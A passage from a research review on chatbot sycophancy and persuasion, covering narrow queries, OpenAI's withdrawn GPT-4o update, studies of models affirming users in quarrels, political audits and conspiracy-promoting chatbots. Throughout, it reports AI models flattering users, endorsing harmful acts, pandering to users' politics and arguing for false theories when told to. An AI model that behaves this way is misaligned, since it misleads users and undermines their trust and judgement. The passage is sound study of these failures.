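All the human experiments described here used models that companies have since replaced. Leung and Urminsky used ChatGPT 3.5 for their test of opposite queries, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4, and Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o. A newer chatbot that searches the web would probably make fewer of the mistakes that Jacob and colleagues found. But more accurate answers would not necessarily remove the narrow search effect, because a list of only risks is one-sided even if it is accurate.

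How a company handles a user's query may matter more than how capable the model is. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used GPT-4, sometimes rewrote slanted queries before searching, such as changing "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". Urminsky said the narrow search effect disappeared on topics where Bing did this. But Bing did not do this consistently, and in an experiment with 296 people, opposite queries about caffeine still led to different beliefs.

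Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested more recent models. They argue that wording a prompt can be a form of selective exposure, like choosing a newspaper, though users may not know they are doing it. The study involved no users. The researchers sent 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to gravity, to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, and required a yes or no answer with a short explanation.

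Every prompt began with a belief, for example that abortion is totally justified. Some then asked the model to focus on evidence for or against the belief, while others asked only whether it was true or whether its opposite was true. Each belief appeared in both a positive and a negative form. A model that took the same position on an issue however the prompt was worded would agree with the user half the time, so a rate well above 50% suggests that the wording influenced the model.

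| Model | Followed an instruction to support or challenge the belief | Agreed with a belief the user only stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% |

An explicit instruction had a large effect on most models, but a stated belief had little or none. Only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano agreed with stated beliefs significantly more than half the time. Making the models reason for longer changed neither result.

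Models sometimes followed instructions to challenge a belief even on matters of fact. When asked to challenge the belief that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, a model could answer that they don't, because the rule fails on a curved surface. This would give a user who wanted to reject the ordinary answer a true but misleading reason to do so. The same tendency could help users who want to test their own views, because most of these models will usually produce counterarguments if asked.

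The yes-or-no format probably understates how much wording affects the models' answers in ordinary use, because a narrow question such as "What are the health risks of coffee?" contains no claim for a chatbot to accept or reject. There appears to be no published experiment on how people's beliefs change when they ask the models released in late 2026 questions like this.

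## When the chatbot agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. For example, if a woman mentions that coffee is ruining her life and later asks the neutral question "How does coffee affect health?", the chatbot may give an answer that favors her view. A narrow query is a different problem, because the user asks only for the risks of coffee and the chatbot correctly lists them.

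At first, researchers mostly measured sycophancy with questions that have right answers. Batista and Griffiths cite a study in which remarks such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time, averaged across seven model families. In another study, on medical and mathematical questions, models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases but gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Most of the newer models that Adas and colleagues tested hardly moved towards a belief when the user only stated it. These tests differ too much to show whether models have improved. They also don't cover the advice people ask for about their own lives, which often has no agreed answer.

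### How ratings reward agreement

The raters who help to train a chatbot sometimes prefer an answer because it takes the user's side. Suppose that in 55% of cases where the user is wrong, raters choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects the mistake. The program that predicts their preferences will then score agreement slightly higher. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores best, rather than towards a 55–45 mixture, so it could end up agreeing in far more than 55% of such cases, even though developers usually limit how far this training can change a model.

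*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Raters' preferences are a useful sign of quality at first, but past a certain point, further training to please raters makes answers worse by the standard the ratings were supposed to capture.

Batista and Griffiths list other possible causes. A chatbot may treat a request for help with an idea as a request for support. A model that has learned to produce likely continuations of a text may favour examples that fit what the user has already said. There is also some evidence that, late in a model's processing, a user's stated opinion can override what the model has learned. Several of these causes may operate at once, and researchers do not yet know how much each contributes.

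### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

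OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

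This was the company's early assessment. The company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons mattered, but they are a plausible cause. People who press thumbs-up are judging answers to their own questions, often about their own plans or quarrels, while hired raters have less of a personal stake in the answers they judge.

OpenAI missed this problem when it tested the update. Its automatic tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial could not have shown whether the update was sycophantic, since users also tend to approve of a chatbot that wrongly tells them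 they are right. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The most detailed study of sycophancy in personal advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They measured how often a model affirmed something the user had done or planned to do, rather than whether it agreed with a factual claim. A chatbot can affirm a user's actions while contradicting what they say, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them.

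The researchers used 11,587 prompts from three sources. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human responses affirmed the person's action 39% of the time. The researchers report that models did so 48% more often, or 49% in the paper's summary. The paper's chart shows each model's difference from the 39% baseline, so these figures seem to be percentage points, which would mean the models affirmed users about 87% of the time. If they are relative increases, the rate would be about 58%.

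The second source was r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts in which readers had decided against the poster. Models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one where someone hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top-voted human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate.

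The human figure for these posts was 0% because the researchers selected only posts where readers had voted against the poster. A model that made random errors in both directions would also side with some of these people, and this test doesn't count the times a model blamed someone readers had cleared. The general advice questions are therefore better evidence that models lean towards the user.

The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Models endorsed 47% of these acts, not counting replies that neither endorsed nor rejected them. They often did so in measured language that a reader could easily mistake for a considered opinion. In one example from Stanford (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model called this "unconventional" and attributed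 it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

### Which people should a chatbot be compared with?

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in Science in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison between chatbots and people. Meng objected that popular online comments and expert responses may not represent how people behave in real social situations, where they are often sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Someone who tells a friend about a quarrel will probably get more sympathy than someone who asks thousands of strangers to vote on it. Meng also warned that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

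In their response, also headed *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that no single group of people is the right comparison, because users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the quarrel because users often expect a chatbot to be neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers instead of Reddit voters. They left open whether a comparison with friends would make the gap larger or smaller.

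Meng's objection applies to the claim that chatbots agree with users more than people do, but it applies less to the claim that this agreement misleads users. Most people know that a close friend will tend to take their side, so they can allow for it. They may not do this with a chatbot if they think it is impartial.

### How an agreeable reply affects people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum, as the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how justified they had been and how willing they were to repair the situation, for example by apologising.

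In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic version than with the other, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | First imagined-quarrel study (804 people) | Second imagined-quarrel study (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
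|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likely to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

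The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, as we would expect if they were weighing the reply against other evidence, since they knew far more about their own quarrels than about ones they had just read. However, nobody knew who had been in the right in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some of the people who became more confident may have been correct.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of agreement from that of disagreement. The disapproving replies may have persuaded people to apologise, while the agreeable ones had little effect. The researchers explain that a neutral condition was hard to create because readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. The results show that it matters whether a chatbot endorses or criticises someone, but they don't show how much worse off a person is after consulting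 an agreeable chatbot than if they had consulted nobody.

Two variations help explain the effect. In the first study, whether replies were warm and informal or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated that reply higher, but the reply influenced both groups equally. Simply telling users that advice comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them.

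Sycophancy affected people more when they thought the adviser was objective. Cheng and colleagues find this concerning because participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or honest. But they measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it at random, so some people may have called the reply objective because they had already accepted it.

The last row of the table suggests a commercial incentive for sycophancy, and Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct the problem. They propose that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. Each participant used only one version, though, so the ratings in that row don't show which version people would pick after trying both. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that their participants did not prefer greater sycophancy.

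### Two audits of political agreement

Two audits from 2026 seem to disagree about whether chatbots adapt their politics to the user. For *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The model took on five political identities, from populist right to anti-establishment left, and three tones (confrontational, curious and sympathetic). It never named its ideology but argued for a set of views on immigration, elections and vaccines. According to the summary of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

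Timoneda's September 2026 audit used 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. The simulated user revealed a view over seven messages, asked a neutral question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges classified each answer and rated its position. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing either. The table shows the results for abortion, with positions rated from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

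| System | Share of answers that were refusals | Average position given to different groups of users, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Not given |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

Five of the six systems avoided taking sides most of the time, but how often they did so sometimes depended on the user's politics. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 usually answered, and was clearly more supportive of legal abortion when the user was liberal.

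All six systems moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but none did on whether Nazism was wrong. On climate change, four systems' answers to strong sceptics and strong believers differed by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Grok was the main exception. It scored 9.64 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 when the user was strongly sceptical. Timoneda concludes that the systems agree less readily with users on political questions because of how developers set them up, since the same systems readily agree with users on other topics.

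### Why the audits differ

Timoneda's simulated user asked for an opinion, while Bisbee and colleagues' simulated user had instructions to debate the chatbot and win it over. It ended the conversation when it thought it had succeeded or never would. The 60–90% figure therefore partly measures how often a chatbot gives way in an argument, as judged by the simulated user trying to win it. A chatbot that politely conceded a few points might have counted as persuaded, though the same reply could have counted as a refusal under Timoneda's rules.

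How much of the agreement is pandering also depends on the views being tested. Bisbee and colleagues' liberal user argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure and that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety, so a chatbot that agreed would mostly have been stating the expert consensus. The conservative user's positions included some that many people would accept in part, such as the right to question official medical claims. We can't call all of this agreement pandering without knowing what a chatbot would have said to a neutral user.

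Another reason Bisbee and colleagues expect their method to overstate the problem is that the model playing the user expressed political views more clearly and consistently than most people do, which made those views easier for the chatbots to infer. They describe their estimates as an upper bound.

The two audits' results are more alike on factual questions. After each conversation, Bisbee and colleagues asked the chatbot the same factual questions. Asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 election, ChatGPT gave the most conservative users a plain "no" about 60–70% of the time, and centrists and liberals more than 85% of the time. Its other answers tended to mention concerns or allegations before saying there was no good evidence. Whoever was asking, both chatbots nearly always said vaccines do not do more harm than good, and their answers about the main cause of global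 warming changed little. Chatbots seem to adapt to users more when they can do it by changing emphasis than when they would have to say something plainly false.

Timoneda's data may explain much of the remaining disagreement. In an analysis not planned in advance, Timoneda examined the replies that systems gave while the user was still describing their views on abortion. By the last of these messages, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Yet DeepSeek refused to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions that followed. A user could feel that the chatbot agreed with them even though it had declined to give an opinion when asked. Bisbee and colleagues measured something closer to these earlier replies.

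The audits also tested different models. Bisbee and colleagues tested GPT-4o, while Timoneda tested GPT-5.5. An update can change a system's behaviour in ways that an average hides. Timoneda found that Grok 3, when it answered on abortion, moved towards both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. If refusals count as 5, the two versions' average positions were 5.10 and 4.72, which looks like almost no change. Companies have since replaced several of the models in both audits.

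### Memory and long conversations

The longer someone talks to a chatbot, the more chance it has to adapt to them. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research in which long-term conversations led models to mirror users' views, and Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* links this to the personal details a chatbot stores. OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update found cases where memory had made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory increases it in general.

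Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbots' messages became more similar in meaning to the user's as a conversation went on, but only by 0.0016 per round, when typical similarity scores were between 0.65 and 0.80. Ten more rounds would add less than 0.02. Messages can also become more similar simply because a chatbot discusses the user's points more closely, even to disagree with them. The political shift that the Algorithms+Elections audit linked to ChatGPT's memory was also small.

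### What three agreements are worth

Even a small tendency to agree can mislead a user who doesn't know about it. Suppose a man is 60% sure that his landlord has broken their contract, and asks an adviser three times, describing different evidence each time. An honest adviser agrees with him 80% of the time if he is right and 30% if he is wrong. A sycophantic adviser agrees 95% of the time if he is right and 90% if he is wrong.

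His starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Each agreement from the honest adviser multiplies them by 80/30, or about 2.67. After three agreements, the odds are 1.5 × 2.67³, or about 28 to 1, a probability of 97%. Each agreement from the sycophantic adviser multiplies the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06, so after three they are about 1.76 to 1, a probability of 64%.

| Agreements so far | Justified confidence, honest adviser | Justified confidence, sycophantic adviser |
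|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One | 80% | 61% |
| Two | 91% | 63% |
| Three | 97% | 64% |

The sycophantic adviser has told him almost nothing, but he sees the same three agreements whether the adviser is sycophantic or honest. If he mistakes the sycophantic adviser for the honest one, he will be 97% sure when he should be 64% sure.

The same numbers give an estimate of how many people this could mislead. If 1,000 people each start 60% sure and 60% of them are right, 400 are wrong. The honest adviser would agree three times with about 11 of those 400, while the sycophantic one would agree three times with about 292.

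The calculation assumes that the three answers are independent. If he asks the same question three times and gets the same answer for the same reasons, he has in effect had one piece of advice, which would justify only 80% confidence even if the adviser were honest.

### When a chatbot chooses the evidence

Batista and Griffiths also work out what happens to a group of users when a chatbot selects examples to fit each person's guess. Suppose 100 people have evidence that makes rule A 60% likely and rule B 40% likely, and they guess in proportion to it, so 60 name A and 40 name B. The chatbot then gives each person examples that fit the rule they named. If everyone sticks to their guess, then with enough examples 60 people become nearly certain of A and 40 become nearly certain of B. The group's average confidence in A is still 60%, although almost everyone now feels sure. Batista and Griffiths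 prove the general version of this result. If the examples had come from the world instead, nearly everyone would have ended up believing the true rule.

They tested the idea on 557 people with a new version of Wason's number task. The rule this time was "all three numbers must be even", and the first example was again 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received another set of numbers from GPT-5.1. Wason's students had chosen which sets to test, but here the chatbot chose them, and every set it was supposed to show fitted the true rule.

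The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions. One version chose sets of numbers that fitted the participant's guess, another chose sets that contradicted it, and a third presented random sets of even numbers. An "agreeable" version praised the participant's thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to show. The default version had instructions only for running the task.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to last round |
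|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | Not given |
| Sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and they also grew more confident. Those who saw random even numbers were five times as likely to find the rule. Most of them still failed, so it was appropriate that they had become much less confident.

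Number sets that contradicted a person's guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because they still followed a pattern. For someone who guessed "increases by two", the researchers give the example of 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but suggests another wrong one, that the numbers go up in equal steps. A random set such as 20-4-38 would rule out both.

Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, including the one between sets that fitted the guess and sets that broke it. More people also dropped out of the random condition, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sets. Even if all of these dropouts had failed to find the rule, about a quarter of the random group would have found it, so the main result seems secure.

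It is less clear that the default chatbot was being sycophantic. A teacher who gives a student more examples of a pattern may choose similar ones for clarity rather than to please, and the effect on the student would be the same. The task was also brief and nobody had a stake in the answer, so it doesn't show how much selected examples affect beliefs people care about.

### Delusional spiralling

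A few chatbot users have become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after very long conversations. Journalists and some researchers call this "AI psychosis" or delusional spiralling. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy alone could cause it. Their simulated users updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and were neither gullible nor unwell. Half of them became deluded when the chatbot was always sycophantic, and restricting the chatbot to facts or warning users reduced the problem too little to solve it (PPC Land, *Always-sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*).

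Restricting a chatbot to facts doesn't stop it from confirming a user's beliefs, because it can still choose which facts to mention. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, the chatbot that confirmed people's guesses about a rule could do so using only sets that followed the rule.

The adviser example shows why a warning might not be enough. Suppose someone tells the man with the landlord that half of all advisers are sycophantic, but he can't tell which kind he has. If he is right, the chance of three agreements is about 68%, the average of 51% for an honest adviser and 86% for a sycophantic one. If he is wrong, it is about 38%, the average of 3% and 73%. Three agreements should therefore raise his confidence from 60% to about 73%. The warning helps him a lot, since he might have reached 97% without it. But if his adviser is sycophantic, he is still more confident than the 64% he would settle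 on if he knew that.

He should also become more suspicious of the adviser. Three agreements in a row are much more likely from a sycophant, so by the end he should think there is a 72% chance that he is dealing with one. A real user would find this harder, because nobody can tell them how often a particular chatbot agrees with people who are wrong.

The simulation shows one way delusions could develop, but not how often this happens. Real users can ask a friend, look something up or get bored. They can also be less careful than the simulated users, and some may have been unwell before they used a chatbot.

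### Slanted facts and flattering words

Sycophancy can mean selecting facts that suit the user or praising the user, and a chatbot may do both. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment that separated the two. Participants learned from an AI about ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly assigned the AI's information to favour or oppose the system, and its tone to be neutral or highly flattering. In what appears to be the experiment's chat tool, hosted by Syracuse University, participants are asked to continue for three to five exchanges.

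Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both had less effect on people who already knew about the voting system, perhaps because they had more evidence to weigh against what the AI told them. People who tend to think of machines as objective were more easily swayed by slanted information. Oddly, people who already trusted AI were less easily swayed by slanted information, so trusting AI and thinking it is impartial may be different things.

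The researchers chose a little-known policy and assigned the slant without regard to what people believed, so their experiment shows how content and tone can influence someone with a weak opinion, rather than what happens when a chatbot agrees with a strong one. But two other results also suggest that tone matters less than content. In Cheng and colleagues' study, a warm style made no significant difference to how people judged their quarrels. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, a chatbot that lavished praise on people did no worse than the default one at helping them find the rule. Removing a chatbot's compliments without changing its choice of facts would probably make it less irritating but not much less misleading.

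## When the chatbot disagrees with the user

Experiments on how people respond when a chatbot contradicts them seem to conflict. In some, people become more confident when a chatbot agrees with them but take little notice when it disagrees. In others, a short conversation with a chatbot weakens firmly held beliefs, including beliefs in conspiracy theories. Both results could be right if the experiments differed in something important, such as the topic, whether people thought the chatbot was fair, or how much evidence it gave.

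### When disagreement seems to have no effect

Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) studied how 482 adults reacted to an AI's views on personal dilemmas that had no right answer. People became more confident when the AI agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. They did, however, see the AI as more like a machine and less worth using again when it disagreed.

People may have good reason to ignore a chatbot on such questions. Someone deciding whether to leave a job knows far more about the job than the chatbot does. But then the chatbot's agreement shouldn't count for much either, because an adviser's agreement is a reason to become more confident only if its disagreement would be a reason to become less so.

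The man in the earlier example is 60% sure that his landlord has broken their contract. His honest adviser disagrees with him 20% of the time if he is right and 70% if he is wrong. Of 100 people in his position, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The adviser disagrees with 12 of those who are right and 28 of those who are wrong. Only 12 of the 40 people who hear disagreement are therefore right, so if the adviser disagrees with him, his confidence should fall from 60% to 30%.

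The sycophantic adviser disagrees only 5% of the time when he is right and 10% of the time when he is wrong. By the same steps, disagreement should lower his confidence to 43%, while agreement should raise it only to 61%. When a chatbot agrees with nearly everything, its rare disagreements can be much more informative than its agreement.

An average confidence score can also hide the fact that some people changed their minds. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people short descriptions of patients and asked them to choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence. An AI voice then confirmed or contradicted their choice, and they chose and rated again. Confidence rose after confirmation and barely moved after contradiction, much as Atamer and colleagues found. But people changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted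 them, compared with 1.2% where it confirmed their choice. Average confidence could stay level if those who switched were about as sure of the new diagnosis as of the old one.

These participants were mostly the researchers' contacts, and they judged invented patients. People might be more reluctant to give up a diagnosis of themselves. Still, the experiment shows that steady confidence doesn't prove that people ignored the AI.

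Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a user study in which people discussed opinions with four AI personas that varied in sycophancy. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the personas. Discussing a question may make people more confident whichever side the AI takes, which would partly offset any doubt its disagreement creates.

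IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments in which people whose expectations had been met tended to reject contradictory suggestions from an AI, often assuming that it was malfunctioning. That can be sensible, because if everything else fits what you expected, a fault in the AI may be the most likely explanation for one odd suggestion.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

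Believers in conspiracy theories should be among the people most likely to dismiss a chatbot that contradicts them, since many of these theories explain away the evidence against them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether a chatbot could persuade them. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A language model summarized the belief in a single statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot then argued against the theory, responding to each person's reasons, and participants rated the statement again.

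In two experiments, the effect sizes (d) were 0.79 and 1.15, unusually large for an attempt to correct such beliefs. The effect had not noticeably faded two months later.

People might have changed their beliefs because the evidence persuaded them, because they deferred to a machine that the researchers had described as neutral, or because the conversation was patient and friendly. The change could also have come from the way the researchers measured belief. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in two new experiments with 2,193 people, the first using GPT-4 and the second using GPT-5.2.

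| Version of the conversation | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | First | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | First | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | First | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | First | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | First | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | First | 3.8 |
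| Standard | Second | 14.6 |
| One message from the AI, with no conversation | Second | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | Second | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts and arguments made a clear difference. Without them, the AI still told people the theory was false, but it relied on stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking someone to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoned argument together, so the experiment can't show which of them people needed.

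The other comparisons are less conclusive than they appear in the table. The first experiment could reliably detect only changes that cut the effect by more than half, so it could have missed a smaller reduction from a warning or a debate format.

On average, people were also far from fully converted. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which still leans towards believing. But 23% of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false ended up thinking it more likely false, compared with 1.5% of people who had talked about something else. Even among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, belief fell by 9.8 points more than it did among those who talked about something else. The equivalent figure for people who considered their theory less important was 14.7 points, but the difference between the two groups could be due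 to chance.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject any evidence they don't like. It fits the earlier finding that people on both sides of an issue usually shift their views towards the evidence. Many of these believers may never have met anyone who knew enough about their theory to answer their reasons for believing it.

### The same method in reverse

A method that persuades people with apparent facts could also make them believe something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. The table shows how far belief moved on the same 100-point scale.

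| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The chatbot's arguments for conspiracy theories persuaded people about as well as its arguments against them, except when the researchers told it to be accurate. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. GPT-5.2 was the only newer model that usually did not follow instructions to promote a theory and argued against it instead. People assigned to the version told to promote a theory believed it 14 points less afterward.

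Telling GPT-4o to be accurate worked partly because it sometimes argued against the theory when it had to stick to the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as usual. It could persuade people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, just as a sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user without making a false statement.

Given these results, the debunking experiments show that people respond to what looks like evidence, but not that they can tell good evidence from bad while talking to a chatbot. The participants in these four experiments started out unsure, with beliefs averaging about 55 in the first, so they were easier for both chatbots to persuade than firm believers or sceptics would be. Someone who had already decided that the Moon landings were real might be much harder to mislead.

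Some results suggested that the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted their belief by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. After the pro-conspiracy conversations, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Conversations against a theory also cut the share of people willing to post publicly in support of it by 24 percentage points, while conversations for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model.

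In the first experiment, people found the pro-conspiracy chatbot less adversarial than the debunking one and rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). Costello and colleagues suggest that this is because people had picked theories they found partly believable, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgement. Yet the debunking chatbot changed their beliefs by about as much as the pro-conspiracy one did.

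### Looking up politics and history

Most people who use chatbots are looking for information, and nobody has instructed the chatbot to change their minds. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether using chatbots this way leaves people better or worse informed. Their survey after the 2024 general election found that about a third of chatbot users, an estimated 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look up politics or current affairs.

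In one study, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on four topics, including immigration and climate change. They then researched two of the topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated all the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. People using chatbots finished about two minutes sooner.

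In a further study with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. This is surprising because chatbots with similar instructions have strongly affected people in other studies. Opposite effects may have partly cancelled out in the averages. A chatbot that argues for a random side pushes some people towards the truth and others away from it, and one that supports existing beliefs strengthens both correct and false ones.

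The averages also combine people whom the chatbot contradicted with people who were already right, so they can't show how well it corrected mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* adds that its results may not hold for newer models. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old. The study is still good evidence that contradiction doesn't stop people learning from a chatbot overall, because belief in the false statements should have fallen less if users had rejected every unwelcome fact.

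Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues studied a less obvious kind of disagreement, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two little-known events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some participants read Wikipedia, and others read a plain, liberal or conservative summary that the researchers had requested from GPT-4o. All the summaries were accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis. Participants then gave their views on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

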